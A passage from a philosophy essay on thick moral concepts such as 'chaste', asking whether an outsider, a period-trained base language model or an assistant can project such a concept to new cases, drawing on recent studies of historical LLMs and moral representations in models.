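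Even so, a court can settle a hard case, and the lawyer can then report the result. But the villagers have been arguing for months about the widow who remarried within the year. The visitor can say which side has the better argument, given what they all care about, but perhaps their shared concerns favour neither side. The villagers might then settle the question by gradually coming to agree, and their children would learn the word partly from the widow's case. The visitor's verdict could not have that effect unless the villagers adopted it. So an outsider might follow a thick concept as well as anybody and still have no part in deciding how it develops.

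It may also be easier to be an insider to law than to a concept like "chaste". Hart thought people could accept legal rules for many reasons, including tradition, and that judges could apply them because doing so is the settled practice of judges. Raz held that accepting the law in the full sense means accepting it morally, and that someone who makes committed statements merely out of self-interest is insincere. If Hart was right, a judge can take the internal point of view without admiring the law. A villager who calls people unchaste only because that is how people there talk seems much less of an insider, and he is more like the visitor than like his neighbours.

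### If nobody made committed statements

People who make detached statements speak from a point of view that they need not hold. Somebody else usually holds it, but this does not seem to be necessary. A historian can say that under Hammurabi's Code, which dates from Babylon nearly four thousand years ago, a builder must die if his house collapses and kills the owner, though nobody accepts this rule any more. It may even be possible to make detached statements about rules that nobody has ever accepted. If an inventor prints the rules of a board game that nobody ever plays, a reader can still say what a player must do after throwing a six.

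Both of these cases involve a text. Suppose instead that a village has an unwritten rule about chastity, and that everyone there has privately stopped caring about it but believes the others still care. A mother warns her daughter that walking home with the miller would be unchaste, but only to keep her out of trouble with the neighbours, who warn their own daughters for the same reason. All of them are making detached statements, though none of them knows that the others are. Hart held that a social rule exists only if at least some people regard it as a standard for the group. By that test the village no longer has a rule about chastity, though an observer who only recorded its warnings and gossip might not notice for years.

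The villagers' statements about familiar cases could still be true or false, because they all remember what their parents minded and why. A case their parents never discussed, such as the first couple to exchange photographs, would be harder, because the villagers would all be guessing what the others thought. They might still work out the right answer if they remembered their parents' reasons well enough. Otherwise, they might all come to agree that exchanging photographs was unchaste merely because somebody had said so first. FitzGerald and Goldie suggested that people who apply a thick concept coolly depend on others who do not. Although the people they depend on may be dead, this seems right in the long run for a concept that nobody has written down.

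## A language model trained only on the text of one period

A concept can survive in writing after everyone who used it has died. A historian who learns it from their letters and sermons still brings her own upbringing to them, and she knows what happened later. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers trained language models only on the writings of a past period. These models are the closest real case to a learner with one society's texts and no other source of values. If one of them could predict how people of its period would apply a word like "chaste" to new cases, this might bear on whether McDowell's observer, who records usage without trying to understand it, has to fail at such predictions.

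### How a base model learns

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. During training, a program looks up the token that actually follows and computes a penalty of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is 1 bit if *p* was a half, and about 10 bits if *p* was one in a thousand. The program then slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the penalty would have been smaller. It does this for billions of tokens.

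The model learns to predict text without definitions or labels showing which words are evaluative. Suppose the text contains many sentences like "She had been seen with him in the barn, and her brothers would not speak of it." The model will predict "brothers" better if its parameters reflect some connection between a girl's reputation and her family's shame. The same connection may help it predict sentences about hidden letters, and this kind of generalization lets a model handle sentences that never occurred in its training.

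A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text, so it answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further to behave in a chosen way.

### Models that stop at a date

Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, object to the easier method of asking a modern model to write as if the year were 1913, because the model has already absorbed what came later and no prompt can fully remove it. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that showing a modern model examples of period prose did not make its own prose fit the period. Further training on old texts produced imitations that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. Underwood and his colleagues tentatively concluded that researchers may have to train models on period prose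 from the start.

Göttlich and colleagues trained the Ranke-4B family of language models only on text from before a cutoff date, which differs between models. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model trained on books, newspapers, patents and case law. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM and is also the source of the Ranke-4B figures below. The training text for *GPT-1905* ends just before Einstein's first papers on relativity.

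| Model | Training text | Tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | Up to a date between 1913 and 1946 | 80 billion | 4 billion |
| talkie-1930 | English, before 1931 | 260 billion | 13 billion |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 54 billion | 7.24 billion |
| GPT-1905 | English, before 1905 | about 40 billion | 3.29 billion |

Further training can bring in modern values. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on questions and answers taken from sources such as old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, then trained it further by favouring responses that Claude, a modern assistant, rated highly. They admit that this inevitably made talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and after this process an earlier version wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting an answer only if its words, apart from a few function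 words such as "the", came from a source passage written before 1913. Even so, Claude wrote the first thousand questions. The base models, which have not had this further training, are therefore better for studying a word like "chaste".

Later text can also slip into the training material. One of TypewriterLM's answers mentioned the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced this to a serial that the library had dated by its first volume. They warn that leaked social values would be harder to detect than leaked facts. For example, if the training text included a modern editor's introduction to an old novel, a model might do well with "chaste" because an outsider had already explained the novel's sexual morality.

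A model may also be out of date for its own period. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Breen (2026) asked talkie who was president of the United States. One answer was Herbert Hoover, and another was James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. *Meaning and Understanding in the Mind of A Language Model* points out that this kind of training doesn't mark when a text was written. So talkie mixes the assumptions of a century or more, during which the use of "chaste" could have changed considerably.

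### What the models produce about morals

Göttlich and colleagues write that models like theirs "more reliably reproduce" the beliefs and normative judgments of a period, though they give the detailed results in a public repository rather than in their essay. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model whose output repeats its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. But being able to repeat a community's views is not enough to judge a new case.

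Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, compared talkie's moral verdicts with old opinion polls, though they mainly wanted to know whether using talkie would change modern people's beliefs about the past. They turned twelve survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household, and had talkie complete each with a one-word judgment and then a reason. For example, it described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". They drew 25 answers to each item and generally used the side that appeared most often.

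Talkie's side matched the public's on five of the eight items based on early Gallup polls. This is weak evidence, since coin flips would match at least five of eight more than a third of the time. The polls, which began in 1935, also came later than talkie's text. Yakura and colleagues therefore treat the agreement as evidence about the model's "voice" and not as a test against opinion in its own period.

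They also deliberately kept moral words out of the unfinished sentences. Like Brandt's questions to the Hopi about birds, their items therefore show whether the answers express approval of a practice, not how the model would apply a thick concept. A model could consistently give disapproving answers about sex before marriage and still be very bad at predicting what people would call chaste.

### Predicting the word in a new case

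*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest existing test, a set of 866 questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Many questions hide a phrase or sentence from a passage, and a model can be scored by comparing the probability it gives the original words with the probabilities it gives wrong or anachronistic alternatives. The talkie base model favoured the right words in 39.5 per cent of these passages, compared with 18.2 per cent for a model of the same size trained on the modern web. Underwood and colleagues also suggest taking pieces of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how the probability of each one varies with date, nationality and genre. They think no model they tested is good enough for this experiment yet.

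A test for thick concepts could work in a similar way. Suppose a whole country once shared the village's sexual morality and left behind billions of words, and a researcher trains a base model on everything written there up to 1900. The first telephones arrive in 1901. In 1903 a mother writes in her diary that her engaged daughter talks to her fiancé every evening on the upstairs telephone with the door shut, and that this is unchaste. A few pages later she writes that her niece does the same on the telephone in the hall, where the whole family walks past, and that this is chaste. Nobody has printed or scanned the diary.

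The researcher gives the model each entry up to the verdict and looks at the probabilities it assigns to the two words. Suppose they are as follows.

| Where the girl telephones | "unchaste" | "chaste" | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstairs, door shut | 0.06% | 0.02% | 3 to 1 |
| In the hall | 0.01% | 0.04% | 1 to 4 |

The percentages are small because the mother could have written hundreds of other words, so the odds are more informative. Moving the telephone changes the odds by a factor of twelve, in the direction the diary supports. If the model had only learned to associate "unchaste" with an engaged girl talking to a man, the odds would have been about the same in both cases.

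The researcher would need hundreds of cases from many writers, not just one diary. These should include cases where the obvious association is misleading, such as a man breathing into a drowning woman's mouth to revive her. The researcher should also test how the model's predictions change when the facts do. If the mother later learns that an aunt was sitting in the upstairs room all along, and takes back what she wrote, then adding the aunt to the first entry should make the model less likely to predict "unchaste". Without such checks, a model might predict the verdicts people reached on false information and still not identify what the word applies to.

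A good score could also come from memory. If a magazine had once printed the diary, the model might reproduce it. To check for this, Underwood and colleagues chose 16 books containing names that nobody could have inferred, and had four models fill in the missing names. The models got none right in 240 attempts. This suggests that they had not memorized exact wording, but a model could still pick up stock judgments from its training text. If it had read an 1895 sermon on the dangers of the closed door, that might be enough for it to judge the upstairs telephone correctly. The researcher should look for passages like that and, if she can afford it, train the model again without them. Underwood and colleagues think it is too late to keep a historical test truly secret, since the past is finite and much of it is already public. They recommend letting researchers leave chosen volumes out of the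 training text.

The records would also cover only part of the society. The mother could write, had time to keep a diary, and had descendants who kept it. The dairymaid who shared a blanket with a shepherd probably left nothing. Books from Harvard Library's collections make up nearly 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's text, while the proceedings of London's Old Bailey court, a rare source of ordinary people's speech, make up 0.07 per cent. If the test cases came from the same sort of people as the training text, the model could score well even if its predictions didn't match how servants used the word. Servants' letters would make a better test, but if the model did badly on them, the researcher would have to consider whether servants had a somewhat different concept. Earlier periods would be harder still. *presci-6L256d*, a tiny model whose training text stops at 1543, had only 306 texts to learn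 from.

Nobody seems to have run such a test on a thick concept. A failure today would show little, because period models are still weak. In one test by Luo and colleagues, the best version of TypewriterLM correctly described and dated only 6.2 per cent of the events before its cutoff. Commercial models are much stronger. When models had to write the missing passages themselves in *Chronologic*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 93 and talkie at most 6.3. But GPT-6 Astra's training text includes a century of later writing about the period, so its success on a thick concept would not show what can be learned from the period's own texts.

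### Whether success would refute McDowell

If a later model passed the test and had no values of its own, it would seem to have mastered "chaste" without sharing the outlook behind the word or being told what that outlook was. This would seem to count against McDowell's argument and to help Jackson, Pettit and Smith, who thought that learners must have a neutral pattern to go on. A trained model is a very long calculation. Given the parameters and enough time, a clerk with no opinion about chastity could work out by arithmetic the probability the model gives to "unchaste". One could see the calculation as the rule that the observer in the village would have reached if he had revised his notebook often enough.

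A few hundred correct predictions would not refute McDowell, because they do not cover a concept's whole extension. He also needs only one concept that defeats the observer, so he could concede "chaste" and argue from "cruel" instead. And the calculation starts from descriptions of what people did, which may already contain evaluations. If the mother writes that her daughter "stole upstairs" to the telephone, the verb suggests what she thinks of it. A rule that relies on such verbs would sort the mother's sentences correctly without identifying any neutral feature that unchaste acts share.

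McDowell's defenders could say that the test is irrelevant to his observer, who had only a list of acts and verdicts. The model's training text would include sermons on why chastity matters, novels in which a lapse ruins a family, and quarrels in which people give their reasons. Williams's ethnographer would want to read all of this. McDowell doubted that anyone could follow the community's usage without trying to make sense of what it admires, and in these texts people often explain to one another what they admire and why.

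This is a good reply. To answer it, a researcher would have to train a second model on neutral descriptions of acts, each labeled only "chaste" or "unchaste", and find that it did just as well. Such a text would be very hard to produce. Yakura and colleagues considered a similar problem when they imagined training a model on a history without the Second World War. They concluded that someone would have to construct the corpus, because nearly everything written in the period refers to the war. Evaluation is even harder to remove, since deleting "shameful" and "decent" would still leave descriptions of girls who slip out, flaunt themselves or keep their eyes down. If the second model failed, it might only be because the specially written text was too small to learn from. But if it succeeded, including on cases as unfamiliar as the telephone, it would be much harder to maintain that the observer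 must fail.

### Looking for evaluation inside a model

A model might also predict "unchaste" correctly because its parameters have come to represent what the community disapproves of. Its success would then support McDowell's view that following the word's use depends on making sense of the concerns behind it. Two studies from 2026 looked for moral concepts inside modern models, so they are only indirect evidence about models trained only on the text of one period.

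When a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, which can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined fourteen models, half of them base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They started from a psychological theory that people's moral judgments rest on five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find a direction for care, they took the average activation for short scenarios about care and subtracted the average for other scenarios. They could then score any new text by how far its activation lay in that direction.

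They tried this on Reddit posts that human readers had already labelled by moral concern, without giving the models the labels. They found that the directions separated the concerns in much the way the readers had, and that this structure emerged while the models were learning to predict text, before any further training. When they added some of each direction to a model's activations as it ran, its moral judgments shifted predictably. This is evidence that the directions affect what the model writes and are not just a by-product.

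*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared such directions in three base models. The study added liberty to the five concerns and used 40 pairs of sentences for each concern, with one moral and one neutral sentence in each pair. For each concern, a simple classifier called a probe found the direction that best separated the moral sentences from the neutral ones. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common. The moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26 with each other, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts. So the moral concerns are mostly distinct, but they have more in common with each other than the non-moral concepts do.

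Reblitz-Richardson warns that the shared part in this result may be emotional intensity and not anything specifically moral. To fit Hare's analysis, the shared part would have to be a general evaluation, like "good" or "bad", and the rest would have to be description. His analysis also requires the descriptive part to pick out the right acts by itself, which the study did not test. Some of the study's other results fit the opposite view better. When a sentence set two concerns against each other, such as a nurse's compassion against hospital rules, its direction was partly a combination of the directions for the two concerns, but most of it was specific to the conflict.

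The study was also small. Each probe had to fit 2,049 numbers to 64 sentences, and Claude wrote most of the sentences. The theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of this, but the test could not have reached the usual level of statistical significance whatever the result.

Neither study looked at a thick concept of the kind in dispute, which is a more basic limitation. "Sanctity" covers far more than chastity, and a model could identify a passage as being about sexual purity without distinguishing chaste conduct from unchaste. The categories also come from modern psychologists, so they would be etic when applied to the diarists, as the rules about touching and seclusion were.

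A researcher could combine these methods with the telephone test. She would first find the direction that separates approval from disapproval in the period's writing, using subjects unrelated to sex, such as cheating at market or neglecting a field. She would then remove that direction from the model's activations while it processed the diary. If the odds still depended on whether the telephone was upstairs or in the hall, the model might have something like the neutral equivalent of "chaste" that Hare believed in. If they no longer did, but the model still predicted other facts about the house correctly, its use of the word would seem to depend on representing what people disapproved of. Either result would be open to dispute, because the model might represent disapproval of a girl's conduct separately from disapproval of a dishonest grocer. Even if the researcher found that the model represented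 the mother's disapproval, it might represent it only as hers, much as the ethnographer can have her hosts' values in mind without holding them.

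## Whether a general language model resembles the ethnographer, the native speaker or neither

Models trained on one period's writing are still rare and weak. Most people use general models, which were trained on text from many periods and communities, including sermons, love letters, anthropology and arguments about all of these. Suppose the visitor, home from the village, types her notes on the hidden letters into a general model and asks what the villagers would say if the couple exchanged photographs instead. The model predicts that they would want to know whether the girl's brother had carried the photographs. When she asks for more, it generates a furious letter from the mother to her daughter, then a defence of the daughter in the voice of a modern feminist.

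An ethnographer could have written all of this. The mother would have written a better letter but probably a poor defence. "Native speaker" means someone like the mother, who grew up with the word and lives by it. The dressmaker also grew up with "lewd", but she no longer shares the outlook behind it. The ethnographer and the mother differ in five ways that matter here.

| | Ethnographer | Native speaker |
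|---|---|---|
| How she learned the word | As an adult, with another upbringing behind her | As a child, from people who lived by it |
| The outlook she returns to | Her own | She never left it |
| Whether insiders can correct her | Yes, if they are frank with a guest | Yes, all her life |
| What others can hold her to | The accuracy of her reports and advice | Her accusations, and her own conduct |
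| Whether the concept moves her | Only in imagination | Usually |

Whether a language model resembles the ethnographer or the native speaker depends partly on whether it is a base model or an assistant. A base model continues in the mother's voice if the text begins that way, while an assistant normally answers in the character its developers chose.

### Learning with no earlier language

A base model is most like a native speaker in how it learned. A careless visitor might translate "chaste" as "faithful" and miss the rest of its meaning, but a base model had no earlier language to translate it into. MacIntyre wanted outsiders to learn the community's language as a second first language, and a base model learns all its languages as first languages. It learned "chaste" from people who used the word in earnest, though also from people who mocked it.

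Pock, Ye and Jared Moore (2023) argue in *LLMs grasp morality in concept* that a model trained on enough text grasps morality "in concept", even if it favours no particular account of what is fair. On their theory, one experience can signify another, as a loud noise signifies danger to an animal, and a concept consists of such connections. The concept of fairness consists of everything that fairness signifies and everything that signifies fairness. A child builds up these connections by hearing what people call unfair, and training on text builds up similar connections among words. Pock and colleagues also think that text records most of what a society means by its values, including the contradictions.

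How closely a model resembles a native speaker in its grasp of a word depends on how much the word's users wrote down. Pock and colleagues admit that cultures with strong oral traditions get lost among the many other voices in the training text. In the village, the girl with the letters and her young man were the first courting couple who could both write. A model would be in the position of someone who had read the ethnography, because nearly everything it could read about the village's word would come from the visitor and other outsiders. It has a much better claim to be a native speaker of Victorian English, whose users left many novels and sermons.

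If learning from a community's text were enough to make a model a native speaker, its moral verdicts in each language should follow the speakers' values. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested this by comparing models' verdicts on dilemmas with the decisions and professed values of people who had judged the same dilemmas separately in several languages. The models' verdicts shifted from one language to another, but their connection with the speakers' values was sparse and inconsistent. The dilemmas were about what was permissible, so a model might still follow a community's thick words better than this result suggests.

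A child also learns the word from people whose approval she wants. When she hears her grandmother call a girl unchaste, she notices the tone and may dread being spoken of that way herself. Training penalizes a model for failing to predict "unchaste" in the same way as for failing to predict a comma.

### Whether the model's words mean anything

If meaning lies in relations among words, "unchaste" in a model's output means roughly what it meant in the text the model learned from. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues instead that the output means nothing, however useful people find it. A word can express different concepts on different occasions, as "chaste" can describe a girl or a prose style. The paper argues that the speaker's intention settles which concept the word expresses, and that a model has no such intentions.

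Other philosophers think that words can refer without much help from whoever is using them. On Saul Kripke's account of names, a schoolgirl who knows almost nothing about Cicero can refer to him because the name reached her through a chain of speakers that goes back to him. Burge's patient similarly relies on his community when he talks about arthritis. A model's words come from the same chains, so perhaps they inherit their reference too. But Kripke also required each new speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did, since someone who calls her cat Cicero starts a new chain. The sceptic can ask again where the model's intention is. One could answer that training serves the same purpose as an intention, because it brings the model's use into line with everyone else's. Or perhaps the visitor's intention is enough, because she asks the question and reads the answer in the villagers'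 sense.

Followers of Wittgenstein tend to distrust explanations of meaning by inner states, whether in people or machines. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) surveys several of these followers. Mallory uses Wittgenstein's rejection of meanings as inner objects to explain how models can produce coherent language without understanding it as people do. O'Connor concludes that models' behaviour alone cannot settle whether they take part in language games at all. Winch said much the same about the Pharisee and the tax collector, whose posture does not show whether both are praying.

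Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace these disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are. If they are right, neither better models nor more fluent conversation will end the argument. In the 1960s, people credited ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, with understanding them. Cappelen and Dever point out that this impression soon wears off with ELIZA but survives long conversations with current models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply that better performance could simply strengthen the illusion.

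Researchers can make part of the comparison without deciding whether a word means anything when a model produces it. For example, they can check whether the model's odds of "unchaste" change when a telephone moves from the bedroom to the hall. If the sceptic is right that the model's word means nothing, the model has asserted nothing about the girl and explained nothing to the visitor, but it may still have sorted the cases correctly.

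### Speaking from many standpoints

The ethnographer can reason from an outlook and then leave it behind, and models seem to do this very easily. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, describes Simmons's finding of "moral mimicry", in which the moral justifications models produce follow whatever political identity the prompt suggests. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) is more hopeful about the same flexibility. It argues that computer systems have had to represent people's activities as numbers, losing the context that gives those activities meaning, and that models could now describe the activities in words and keep that context, as ethnographers do.

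Moore allowed that people who have given up a thick concept can still produce sentences with it while playing a role, and he distinguished this from saying something false. A base model could be said to produce such sentences only by playing a role. When it writes the mother's letter, it is not lying about its views on chastity, just as the vegetarian's friend was not lying about bacon.

But the ethnographer also keeps to one role until she has finished with it. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) held a moral scenario and a school of ethical thought fixed, and found that models often applied the school inconsistently to closely related cases. The inconsistency rate reached 78 per cent in the most extreme settings. The study used only a few scenarios and single questions, so that figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Still, a visitor who gave opposite answers about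 the photographs depending on how the question was phrased would not persuade anyone that she had taken up the villagers' point of view.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that no model it tested consistently had a coherent moral policy, and considers two explanations. A model may have a policy that the wording of questions partly hides, or it may have no policy because predicting the next word makes every verdict depend on wording. The comparison with an ethnographer can still hold under the first explanation, since tired people also let irrelevant details sway them, but it is hard to see how it could hold under the second.

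Pock and colleagues see an advantage in this lack of unity. They argue that a single coherent person could not hope to understand everything a society means by "fairness", because its views on fairness are contradictory. That may be true, but a model could contain every view of chastity, as a library does, without following any of them. To answer the visitor's question, it has to keep to the mothers' concerns at least until the end of its answer.

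Some inconsistency comes from values themselves. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, argues that models benefit from the way truths in many subjects fit together, so that known truths help determine others. Truths about values fit together less well, because there are many values and they can conflict without any common measure. Suppose a stranger knocks at a widow's door in a storm, and the villagers prize hospitality as much as chastity. Even all their past verdicts may not determine what she should do. Queloz concludes that people have to do more of this deliberating themselves. His argument is a reason not to rely on a model's advice in such a case, but the ethnographer has no advantage over the model, because she could not derive the answer either. The widow has an advantage over both, since she can decide and live with her decision.

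### How many considerations a model can find

The visitor needed to see what would matter to the villagers before she could predict their verdicts. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) offers the most encouraging evidence that models can do something similar. It uses moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written marking schemes, each listing 10 to 30 things a good analysis should contain. Models had scored rather poorly when an automated judge marked their essays by these schemes. Zhu and Lazar thought this was unfair because nobody fits every relevant point into one essay, so they also had the models write marking schemes and measured how much of the philosophers' lists these covered.

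On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the schemes from three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' points, while the same models' essays had scored 68.2 to 71.9. The models also listed many relevant points that the philosophers had left out. On 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, points found only in the models' lists outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' by 2.26 to 1. The benchmark required criteria to be general, but 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria were not, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

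This is good evidence that models can find more than their essays showed. But covering the lists may not take much insight, because four small models, whose essays scored below 60, covered between 81.2 and 86.2 per cent, about as much as the leading models. A long list of sensible points may cover most of what anybody would think of. The lists also contain nothing about a particular community. If asked about the letters, a model might well mention the girl's privacy, which a philosopher would want in the list but the villagers would not.

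Test cases also tend to pick out the morally relevant facts in advance. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 studies of moral competence in models and found that almost all used scenarios of this kind. Only one made a model find the relevant facts in a raw stream of information. The visitor also picked out a relevant fact in advance when she typed that the letters were under a loose stone, since she had spent months learning that the hiding place mattered. Only three of the studies examined whether a model can tell when it needs to know more, although the visitor's most useful step was to ask how the letters had got into the house.

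### An outlook to return to

The ethnographer has values of her own to return to when she goes home, but a base model has none. When the mother's letter ends, the model continues with whatever text would probably come next, perhaps the daughter's answer or an advertisement.

Assistants have something like a moral outlook of their own. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asked assistants to rank the five moral concerns that Yu and colleagues looked for inside models. By default they favoured care and fairness, roughly as political liberals do, though most said the ranking could change with context. So an ordinary assistant is probably an outsider to "chaste", much as the visitor is. The study presents this as a finding about how assistants talk, and an assistant that ranks care highly may not act accordingly.

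One way developers produce such a profile is Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its own answers according to a written list of principles and is then trained to favour answers that fit them. Pock and colleagues think that this sort of training removes moral systems that a base model already contains and leaves the developers' own values in their place. Consistent with this view, Yu and colleagues found that distinct moral concerns form inside models before any assistant training. Pock and colleagues accept that practical uses require some narrowing of the range of moral systems, and they prefer Constitutional AI to methods that rely on human ratings because its principles could take any form.

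An outlook acquired in this way can interfere with the assistant's work as an ethnographer. *InsideOut* (2025), which studies interview scripts written by models, calls the tendency to adopt some cultures' perspectives by default "insider-outsider bias". A script might have the interviewer speak as a member of one culture and as a curious stranger to another. Human ethnographers have the same fault. The visitor who decided that chastity existed to protect girls had it too, but she could at least discover it when the villagers showed the widow no leniency.

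### Correcting a model and holding it to its answers

Whether a correction lasts depends on what one counts as the model. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the model from the "harness", the program around it that writes its prompts, runs its tools and keeps track of its state. Ordinary use does not change a model's parameters. If the visitor adds that an aunt was in the room, the model can take this into account for the rest of the conversation, and the harness may save a note for the next one. Another user will start without the note. The villagers would have to rely on the developers to train the correction into the model.

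Monti, in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues from Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication that chatbots adapt to what users write without reconsidering the norms behind their own conduct. The visitor could test for this by offering a false correction, such as a claim that the villagers never cared who carried letters. Someone who had lived there would argue with her. An assistant could reasonably give way, because it has only her word for what the villagers care about. Giving way to a false correction about "chaste" in Victorian novels would support Monti's claim more strongly, because there the assistant has plenty of evidence that she is wrong.

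Fenoglio goes further and holds that a model cannot commit itself to anything. To commit oneself is to have a place in a practice where other people can challenge what one says, impose sanctions, and withdraw one's right to be believed. Only the people who use a model's output have such a place, so they decide whether the output is correct and are responsible for relying on it. Fenoglio derives this from what a commitment is, so it would hold however capable models became. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a place.

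This is the best argument that a model resembles neither figure. The ethnographer commits herself to getting the villagers' values right, though not to the values themselves. If she wrongly told a newly arrived girl that photographs were harmless, the girl could blame her, and the villagers might stop confiding in her. On Fenoglio's view, a model that gave the same advice would have made neither commitment.

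Being answerable to others is less clearly part of grasping a concept. Suppose the visitor is shipwrecked on the way home and spends her last years alone, deciding in her notebook whether new cases count as chaste. Nobody will challenge her verdicts, but she can still get them right or wrong. Fenoglio could reply that the visitor learned what a mistake was while others could still challenge her. But that reply is about how people acquire concepts, and Fenoglio would need a further argument to show that nothing could acquire them otherwise.

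Linguistic anthropologists have started to ask what models do in the communities that use them. Lamoureaux, Castelle and Weichselbraun (2026), in *Language machines*, argue that their field long neglected such technologies and should now study models as part of social life. The village shows why this might matter. The visitor's verdict about the remarried widow could settle nothing unless the villagers adopted it. If mothers there began asking an assistant about photographs and believed its answers, those answers would help determine what their daughters meant by "unchaste", although nobody could hold the assistant to them.

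### Whether disengaged grasp requires values of one's own

Someone with a disengaged grasp of a thick concept understands it but is not ready to use it as their own, and a base model is not ready to use any concept as its own. If it could tell when each concept applied, one might say that it had a disengaged grasp of the whole of ethics. No human has been in that position. The visitor is disengaged from "chaste", but she uses "honest", "kind" and "rude" as her own, and perhaps she could not understand the villagers if she didn't.

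One reason to think so is that the ethnographer relies on her own experience of shame to imagine the community's, which Koons's humans could not do with the Martians' horror. But this may be only how people do it. A model has millions of descriptions of shame by people who felt it, and whether these can replace the feeling is partly an empirical question.

Another reason is that people cannot step back from all their concepts at once, because they need some of them to examine the others. This seems true of criticism, since the visitor could not judge that chastity was bad for daughters if nothing seemed bad to her. But following the villagers' usage does not require judging it, so this argument leaves open whether a system with no values could follow it.

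A stronger reason is that the visitor corrects her mistakes. When she hears about the aunt, she withdraws her verdict because she wants to be right about what the villagers' word covers. If she did not care about being right, it would be odd to say she had recognised a mistake. So she seems to need an engaged grasp of at least one evaluative concept, such as "accurate", which is much less than sharing anyone's morality. A swindler who cares for nobody, for example, may be able to tell at once which widow would think it shameful to ask for a receipt. He projects "shameful" very well and uses it only to get money, but he still wants to be right about the widows because the money depends on it.

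A base model does not even want to predict accurately. Training penalized its inaccurate predictions, but nothing corresponds to that penalty when the model runs. One could conclude that the model no more grasps "chaste" than a pocket calculator grasps addition, but we are reluctant to credit a calculator with understanding partly because it can do so little. It cannot find the mistake in a pupil's working or say what the pupil was probably thinking.

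Sorting cases, extending a concept to new ones and spotting what insiders would count as a mistake do not obviously require values, and a system that did all of this reliably would have much of what Moore's disengaged grasp includes. The ethnographic stance requires more, because someone who takes it holds back from an outlook that she could in principle have adopted. A base model does not seem able to adopt the outlook behind a concept such as chastity, so it seems wrong to say that the model is holding back from it.

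An assistant comes closer to taking the stance. Suppose the young man asks it to forge a note from the girl's brother, and it refuses because that would be dishonest. He then asks for help writing a love letter that she will have to hide, and it helps, though it can tell him that her mother would call this unchaste. It acts on "dishonest" but not on "unchaste", as the visitor would. It may not do so reliably, since Snoswell and colleagues report that models' understanding of moral concepts far exceeds their ability to act on it, and that models are not integrated individuals. People also disagree about whether anything moves the assistant or it only behaves as if something did. But the same developers could have trained the same base model towards the mother's character, and then it would have refused to help with the love letter too. Whether an assistant behaves like the ethnographer or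 the native speaker therefore depends largely on a choice its developers made after it had learned the word "unchaste".

That also suggests an experiment. A researcher could make two assistants from one base model, one with the mother's values and one with the visitor's, and give all three models the same unfamiliar cases of chastity. If the base model did as well as the others, it would be hard to maintain that projecting the concept requires values of any kind. If only the assistant with the mother's values did well, those who think outsiders must fail would finally have some evidence. The researcher would have to prompt the models carefully, since base models often do badly simply because they don't treat a question as something to answer.
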